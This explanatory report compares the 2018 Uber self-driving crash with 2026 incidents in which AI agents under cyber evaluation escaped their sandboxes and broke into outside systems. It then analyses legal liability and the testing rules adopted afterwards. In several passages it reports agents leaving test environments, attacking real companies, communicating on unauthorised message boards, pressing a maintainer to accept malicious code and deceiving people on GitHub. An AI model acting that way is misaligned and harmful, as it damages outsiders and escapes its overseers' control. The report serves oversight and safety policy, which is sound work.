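By 1.2 seconds before impact, only emergency braking could have prevented the collision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s² or to increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

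After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The following rough calculation is the author's own. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If a car with starting speed u brakes steadily at a rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by:

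v² = u² − 2ad

Steady braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. However, Uber limited how fast the braking could build up, which would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. Together, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph, even if the system had recognized the danger just as late. Slowing the car would also have given Herzberg slightly longer to get clear.

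### Why the factory brakes were off

The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically, but Uber's design turned it off whenever the self-driving software was on. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. The Volvo's brakes also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British group Thatcham Research replicated the crash on a closed course, using a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

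Uber could have solved the technical conflict before the crash. By the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made recording easier. Uber told the NTSB that this change let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two people in each car.

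The change gave the remaining operator more to do, since she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed the only other person who could have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch for one.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. These violations should have warned the company that the problem went beyond one careless employee. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award in late 2017.

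### What the investigators found

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show that she had not.

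The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying proper attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. The division had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the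 crash. Investigators found no sign that drugs had affected her.

Arizona's weak oversight also contributed to the crash. The state required no application or safety plan from companies whose test cars had a person inside. An order issued less than three weeks before the crash required developers to submit a written statement only if their cars were empty, so Uber, which had an operator in the car, did not have to submit one. The state also had no process for checking the statements it received.

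The last factor was that Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk. Signs on the median prohibited crossing there, but its brick paving looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Her mistake doesn't excuse the test. Pedestrians often cross in the wrong place, and some are drunk or on drugs, so a company that tests on city streets has to plan for them.

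### Why people monitor automation poorly

The NTSB cites studies of automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. Researchers have found that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails. As developers improve a system that relies on a human monitor, the monitor therefore becomes less likely to catch the failures that remain.

The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequences. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that people are "notoriously poor monitors".

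Whether complacency is the right word for watching television at work is debatable. The operator knew that Uber banned phones, and the NTSB itself called her 26.5-second glance deliberate. But she probably wouldn't have watched television in a car she regularly had to correct. Complacency can explain why breaking the rule felt safe without excusing it.

### The criminal cases

In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had reviewed the case because prosecutors in neighbouring Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had a possible conflict of interest. Her letter did not explain the decision, which came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the company's failings.

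Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). If she completes probation, the court may reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

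*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. No one could reasonably be expected to respond to the software's alert, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But the operator's job was to watch the road herself, and if she had, she would have had at least 2 seconds to respond. Prosecutors had good grounds for holding her responsible for not looking. It is harder to see why she alone faced charges, since Uber had decided to turn off the car's factory automatic braking, remove the second operator and seldom check the recordings.

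### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45. Each car again had two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

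The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of the self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

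The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot enforce them, as Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020) points out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, already invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety measures. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments from anyone testing on public roads, and that it evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, although 62 had permits to test in California alone.

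NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety of such systems from this information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. This is a reasonable objection to a detailed technical standard, but NHTSA didn't need a consensus on measuring software to ask how a company would keep its operators attentive.

The current position comes from two NTSB web pages, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which it updated in April 2026, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*:

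| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require safety self-assessments from developers that test on public roads, and evaluate them | Open; NTSB considers the response unacceptable |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it | Open; NTSB is awaiting a response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same process | Closed in December 2020 |
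| Uber's self-driving division | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The NTSB sometimes closes recommendations that nobody has carried out, and by April 2024 Uber no longer owned the division. According to the NTSB, as of April 2026 the federal government and many states still had no requirements for managing the risks of these tests.

Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. Under the guidance, a developer testing at more than 25 mph needed either two people in the car or one person with extra training. Permits were voluntary, but by late 2019 all six developers testing in the state had obtained one, and all six used two people.

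### A person as the last safeguard

Uber's delay gave the operator one second to take over, which was useful only if she was already watching. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert because it was handing back control, and she took the wheel 3 seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but an alert at the start of the delay would probably still have come too late for someone looking at a phone. An operator who may be distracted needs several seconds' warning, and this software didn't detect the danger early enough to provide it.

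The crash supports having a second person in the car, but it doesn't show how much a second person would help. A passenger might have noticed Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away. But two people who have completed the same route dozens of times may both stop paying attention. Automatic brakes and a lower speed limit don't depend on anyone's attention. At the braking rate police measured for this car, it would need about 22 metres to stop from 45 mph and 7 metres from 25 mph, not counting reaction time.

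People who test AI agents would find constant monitoring even harder. The Tempe operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, whereas the runs that ended in Anthropic's break-ins each took many hours. Testers have an advantage because they can usually pause an agent safely while someone decides whether to allow its next action. But a reviewer who approves a long series of harmless actions may also become complacent.

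## Who answers in law when a test harms an outsider

American hacking law depends heavily on what a person meant to do, so it is hard to apply when an AI agent chose the victim. The best starting point is *United States v. Morris*, the 1991 appeal over the Morris worm, because the worm also selected its own targets and did more damage than its author intended.

### What Morris had to intend

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The provision then in force covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged data or prevented its use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access.

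The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to get into the computers, but not that he meant to damage anything. It reached this conclusion because the 1984 version of the law had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the harm, but when Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it mentioned intent only once, next to the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

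The same reasoning protects people who get in by accident. According to the Senate report the judges relied on, Congress wanted to punish people who clearly intended to enter someone else's files, not those whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" or who "stumble into" another's data.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at three universities and could legitimately send mail to other computers on the network. The court replied that he had exploited a hole in the mail program instead of sending mail, and that the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account. By that reasoning, permission to visit a public website does not authorise an AI agent to guess a password there.

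### Three levels of fault in the current law

Congress has since rewritten the damage provision, which now applies to almost any computer connected to the internet. It contains three offences:

| Offence | Fault required for the access | Fault required for the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sending a program, code or command that causes damage | The offence doesn't require access | Intent | 10 years |
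| Accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years |
| Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

The two longer terms apply only if the harm is serious enough, for example if it costs victims at least $5,000 in a year. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Damage means impairing data or a system, so deleting an account would count, but reading a database probably wouldn't. A separate offence covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, even if they damage nothing.

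Anthropic and Irregular believed that their test environments were sealed, and they intended their agents to break only into computers built for that purpose. Leaving the internet connection open was arguably careless, but carelessness about access is not enough for any of these offences. That might change if an employee had suspected that the connection was open and deliberately avoided checking, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

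AISI's position is weaker, since it deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. A prosecutor might call that reckless, but would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, because recklessness in the second offence relates only to the damage. AISI had listed the networks its agents could attack, which is good evidence that it didn't intend them to attack any other networks.

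Testers who carry on after a warning run the greatest legal risk. If a supervisor sees that an agent is inside a stranger's system and leaves the agent running, a jury could infer that the supervisor wanted the access to continue. Senator Josh Hawley has accused OpenAI of continuing its tests despite knowing that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior". But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the independent assessment he cited did not establish when OpenAI found out.

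The content of the warning also matters. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who knew only that agents were exchanging messages would not have known that they were about to break into another company.

### Intent when the agent chose the victim

No court has decided whether a tester intends a break-in when an AI agent selects the target. The Morris judgment suggests that the program's choice is no defence in itself. Morris didn't pick the computers, but he designed the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use. A tester who told an agent to choose a company and attack it would be in much the same position. The testers in the Irregular and AISI cases had instead assigned simulated targets.

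The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so nothing it writes can count as its own intent or knowledge, as the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. Claude Opus 4.7's remarks that it was looking at real users' data, for example, couldn't establish intent on its part. A prosecutor would have to prove the state of mind of the people or company behind the agent, which Hattie thinks will be very difficult if the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw.

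The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues that whether an agent understood that its target was real may affect how investigators judge the testers' supervision, but doesn't settle legal intent. The agent's transcripts could still show what an employee knew, if the employee read them during the run. In most known cases, nobody seems to have read them then.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, suggests that the developers who instruct an agent should answer for the harm it causes (*US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, The Straits Times). He compares an agent to a tool and rejects the idea that agents "break loose". He said audit trails had shown the systems carrying out their instructions.

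Ferguson is right that calling an agent autonomous doesn't excuse the company running it, but his description doesn't fit every incident. AISI had declared some systems out of bounds in its prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up a task that Anthropic's software wouldn't let it abandon. Comparing an agent to a tool also doesn't settle whether anyone had criminal intent, because people can aim a tool at one thing and hit another by mistake.

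Federal criminal charges look unlikely for now. Legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden of proof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel told Hawley at a September hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". After the Tempe crash, prosecutors could charge the operator who was supposed to be watching the road, but an AI evaluation with thousands of runs may have no one in an equivalent role.

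### The 2022 policy on good-faith research

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline hacking cases if the evidence shows that the accused did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users.

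An evaluation that stays inside its own test environment doesn't need this protection, because the testers have permission to attack everything in it. If an agent gets out, the testers might still meet the condition on harm, since it concerns how they designed the work, not its outcome. Testers who had checked every route to the internet and monitored the agent closely would have a reasonable argument. Anthropic and Irregular would have a weaker one because neither had checked those routes. AISI would also struggle, because it let agents with attack skills onto the internet and took three days to notice what they were doing.

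The other conditions are probably harder to meet. An AI evaluation measures what a model can do, whereas the policy protects people looking for flaws in the computer they access. Anthropic wasn't trying to make the real company's website safer when Opus 4.7 attacked it. Testers could argue that measuring dangerous models protects internet users in general, but that stretches the policy's wording. Most would do better to argue that they never intended the access.

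### British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for someone to use a computer intending to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The person need not intend to access any particular computer, so a tester can't escape liability merely because a program chose the victim. But a tester who honestly believes that every reachable machine is part of the test lacks the knowledge that the offence requires.

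A more serious offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, covers people who impair a computer intentionally or recklessly, provided they know they lack authorisation. As in the United States, people who honestly but mistakenly believe they have permission aren't guilty of this kind of offence, even if they are reckless about the damage. The three groups of testers would therefore probably be treated much the same under either law.

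British researchers who deliberately test someone else's system have less protection because the Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith research. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for probing a charity website. He had donated to its tsunami appeal and then worried that the site was fraudulent. The court fined him £400 although he had caused no damage.

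The government has been reviewing the Act since 2021. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. Such a defence would have helped Cuthbert, but it would do less for AI testers, who weren't looking for vulnerabilities in the systems their agents entered.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

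Testers can also get into trouble even with written permission. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies answered an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa and found Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, two penetration testers from the security firm Coalfire. The state's court administration had hired the firm to test its security, including that of its buildings. The men showed the deputies a letter of authorisation, and the deputies phoned the officials named in it.

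The sheriff then arrived and said that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorise a break-in. He arrested both men, who spent the night in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. The state court administration, their client, made their position worse by saying it had not expected the test to include a forced entry. The testers were therefore caught in a disagreement with their client over the test's scope and a dispute between the client and the county over who could authorise it at all.

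Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The burglary charge had been weak from the start, because burglary in Iowa requires intent to commit a felony, assault or theft inside the building. The letter was good evidence that the men had no such intent, but they still went to jail. They sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The Justice Department's policy would not have protected them even if it had existed in 2019, since it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

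The testers in Iowa had permission from a public body that could plausibly claim the authority to give it. When AI testers' agents entered strangers' systems, nobody connected with those systems had given permission. The testers' contracts could authorise attacks on machines belonging to a laboratory or an evaluation firm, but not on those of a real company that happened to share a fictional target's name.

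### Claims for compensation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. The total can include the cost of investigating and repairing a breach. But they can sue only someone who violated the Act, so they face the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. The Act also excludes claims for negligent software design, and a developer might invoke that exclusion if a victim blamed the break-in on the model itself.

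A negligence claim requires the victim to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care, but not that it intended harm. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage, though he wasn't sure the comparison was entirely fair. Anthropic's admission that either it or Irregular could have found the open connection beforehand would help a claimant. But many American courts don't award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss, without injury or property damage, so a company that had only paid its staff to investigate might recover nothing.

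Compensation for lost time is also hard to win through a trespass claim. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent mass emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. The Supreme Court of California ruled that he had not trespassed on Intel's computers, because the emails distracted staff but neither damaged the computers nor stopped them working properly. The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code would face a similar obstacle.

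The platform an agent used may have a simpler case. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract could be the most immediate legal issue in the AISI incident, because GitHub confirmed that the agent violated its terms. That gives GitHub a possible claim without necessarily giving one to the people the agent deceived there.

A contract between an AI laboratory and an evaluation firm can settle which of them pays. It might require the firm to prove the environment is isolated, to carry insurance, or to cover the laboratory's losses if the isolation fails. It can't take away an outsider's right to sue either company. Anthropic has described the open connection as the result of a misunderstanding with Irregular, so a dispute between them could depend on whether their contract clearly assigned the job of checking the connection.

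Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in August whether any victims were considering legal action or whether police had contacted the companies, but they did not answer. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking to be exempted from liability and that he opposes this.

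### Who has to tell the victim

Data-breach laws usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. Under the European Union's GDPR, for example, that organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator. This works poorly when an AI agent breaks in unnoticed, because the victim can't report the breach and the tester, who knows about it, may have no duty to tell anyone.

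A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the known break-ins would not qualify on that ground.

OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government shows the effect of this gap. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered this around 11 August but didn't notify the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. It sent the notice to a low-level public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

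OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian Parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they decided for themselves whether to notify anyone (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). In the United States, Ferguson has suggested that the FTC could use its existing powers against companies that hide data breaches.

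### American inquiries and the Californian lawsuit

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also wants marketing material and content about privacy policies.

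The interest in marketing makes sense, because a company can break consumer law by misleading the public about its safety even if it never meant its agents to hack anyone. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, likewise argues that consumer law covers the acts of autonomous agents but that criminal hacking law may not. He also recalls that in 2024 Ferguson insisted that the FTC must prove substantial, unavoidable injury before it can call a practice unfair. That would be difficult if an agent entered a business's systems without harming its customers, but a case about misleading promises would avoid the problem.

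Hawley opened his Senate inquiry on 9 September with a letter asking OpenAI 16 questions, including why testing had continued, with answers due by 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). A full answer could provide what the independent assessment left out, though a Senate subcommittee can't decide whether OpenAI is liable. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would comply. Members of the House of Representatives had asked for its incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late.

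California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court had ruled on the allegations.

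OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring it to change its practices. That order could matter more than the penalties, because it could directly affect how OpenAI runs its tests.

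### Australia's proposed offence

The Australian Parliament set up a committee on AI in August. In early advice sent to the prime minister on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

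The government ran a separate review of the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. They include mandatory reporting of incidents within a fixed time. The government also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and it intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Australian police told the parliamentary committee that they had not opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hattie said he couldn't tell whether anyone had committed an offence. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, but the police statement doesn't show that.

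The review also asked the government to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent". According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a company would commit this crime if its AI model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. A company that wrongly believed its test environment was sealed could be guilty if it had never taken reasonable steps to check.

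## Testing rules drawn from earlier accidents, and what AI testers have adopted

A court applying Australia's proposed offence would have to decide what careful testers normally do. Two American documents that predate AI agents can help: NIST's 2008 manual on security testing and the 2012 Menlo Report on research ethics. After the 2026 incidents, AI testers adopted many of the precautions in the NIST manual but few of the Menlo Report's protections for outsiders.

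### Rules of engagement

The NIST manual includes a template for rules of engagement, which the tester and the client complete and sign before the test. The template covers the targets, the schedule, the stopping conditions and how to tell the testers' machines from the client's. It also lists contacts on both sides, including the client's incident response team.

The template also covers data. The rules should specify in advance how testers collect, store, send and destroy it. Then, if the security firm testing a retailer finds staff medical records in an unprotected folder, nobody has to decide on the spot whether to keep a copy as evidence.

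AI testers face a similar problem after an accident. If an agent downloads a stranger's records, those records can end up in the transcript of the run, which investigators need to read. Irregular now recommends that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts.

A test's scope can be very specific. Hex (2026), a package registry, published a penetration test report that lists the projects and domains the tester could examine. The tester had access to a staging environment, a close copy of the production system. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), written for the US Navy's test force, has a planning section on off-limits systems. By contrast, the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents didn't state which systems were in scope.

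Some security firms had already learned to give such rules to AI agents. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Evan Peña of the startup Armadin said the firm added rules of engagement after one of its agents tried to leave its test machine to find a flag. Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai described a case from 2019, when a misconfigured firewall led a prototype on a co-founder's home network to begin scanning systems outside that network. If these accounts are accurate, AI developers could have learned from such accidents years earlier. However, both men were describing their own firms, which build security agents.

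Rules of engagement mainly protect the people who sign them. Their only provision for outsiders is that testers must leave certain addresses alone, and outsiders have no say in how much risk the test may take.

### The Menlo Report

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report to help researchers and review boards with studies of networks and computers. It took three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guidance on medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth about law and the public interest.

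| Principle | What researchers should do | Example for an agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Seek informed consent, and consider people the research affects even if they are not its subjects | Consider the open-source maintainers whom the agent might contact |
| Beneficence | Weigh likely harms against benefits, reduce the harms, and plan for any that occur | Estimate what the owner of a wrongly chosen system could lose |
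| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits fairly | Avoid making volunteers spend their evenings on a company's test |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and accept responsibility | Say who is running the test and how to complain |

The most useful part for AI testing is the concern for people who are not research subjects. Under this principle, the University of Minnesota researchers would have had to consider the Linux maintainers' time, even though their review board had ruled that the study was not research on people.

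But the report doesn't specify how much notice is enough or how much harm a useful result can justify, and researchers who want to run a test may overestimate its benefits. Other researchers have had to turn the principles into specific measures, such as the opt-out address provided with the ZMap scans and the impact assessments RIPE NCC promised after its 2010 experiment.

The two traditions complement each other. The NIST manual explains how to stop a test but focuses on the client. The Menlo Report covers outsiders, though without practical instructions such as which connection to cut.

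### Anthropic's new rules

Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one problem, because different controls failed and each failure needs its own remedy. Anthropic made a similar distinction in August, when it said it had relied mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several. It said it had also decided to strengthen the sandbox itself because of OpenAI's incident.

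Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it made changes. It now has a classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found several more configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

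By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both internal and external cyber evaluations. It had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the following rules, which it said it was also following itself:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
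- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in the prompt.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves its scope.

Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a misconfiguration leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the agent to conclude that the internet it can see is simulated.

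The list has no separate rule requiring a working command for giving up, even though a broken one had kept Claude Opus 4.6 working on an impossible task. Checking beforehand that a task can be solved doesn't help if the target breaks during the run.

Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments paused until it could review them or update the classifier. It was also still writing rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when.

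According to Anthropic's post, it moved 150 product engineers to security as part of a drive that began in April, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the move among the changes. Anthropic had also overlooked evaluations during the drive, especially those run by outside firms, so the drive is better evidence of that gap than of Anthropic's response to the incidents.

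### Changes at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI had quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards (Casar, 2026). According to ITPro, OpenAI's report also included plans to improve security around such models. Quarantining a model limits the immediate danger but doesn't establish what testers must do before the next evaluation.

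OpenAI also needed a better way to pass on warnings. Casar writes that an internal team noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated it as significant. A stop mechanism is little use if the people who first notice trouble don't know when to use it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends deciding before a run who will pause it, who will escalate a problem and who will notify the people affected.

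Irregular disabled the evaluation that caused its best-known incident and reviewed the logs. It said it was expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular had also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Irregular wrote only that additional safeguards were in place.

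Most of Irregular's other plans were promises of future work, including a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers and a white paper on best practice. It also wanted to check more systematically for name collisions before each run, since someone may register a fictional company's name after the test's designers have chosen it. Irregular said it normally checks names for overlaps but missed a little-known domain in this case.

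In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out that repeated checks would help only if the domain had appeared after Irregular designed the test. If the domain already existed, Irregular needs a better first check. He also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" and criticised it for giving no dates, no names of the people responsible for the changes, and no criteria for judging them.

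The Record also wrote that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the affected outsiders. Irregular does say in the version on its website that it ensured they were notified, but doesn't say when or by whom.

AISI announced that it was building finer network controls for its cyber ranges, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. It was also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, as well as checks that tasks have a solution within scope. Staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. Permission to test with open internet access should therefore lapse when a more capable model arrives.

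AISI, a government body, addressed these lessons to other evaluators as well, but they are not binding. Anthropic's rules are more detailed but apply only to tests of its own models. The Record reported that Irregular had not said when it would publish its white paper.

### Seven rules and who has adopted them

The earlier accidents suggest seven rules. In the table, "not listed" means the tester's account of its changes doesn't include that rule. The OpenAI column is the least certain because it relies on the company's incident disclosures and Casar's and ITPro's descriptions of its August report.

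| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
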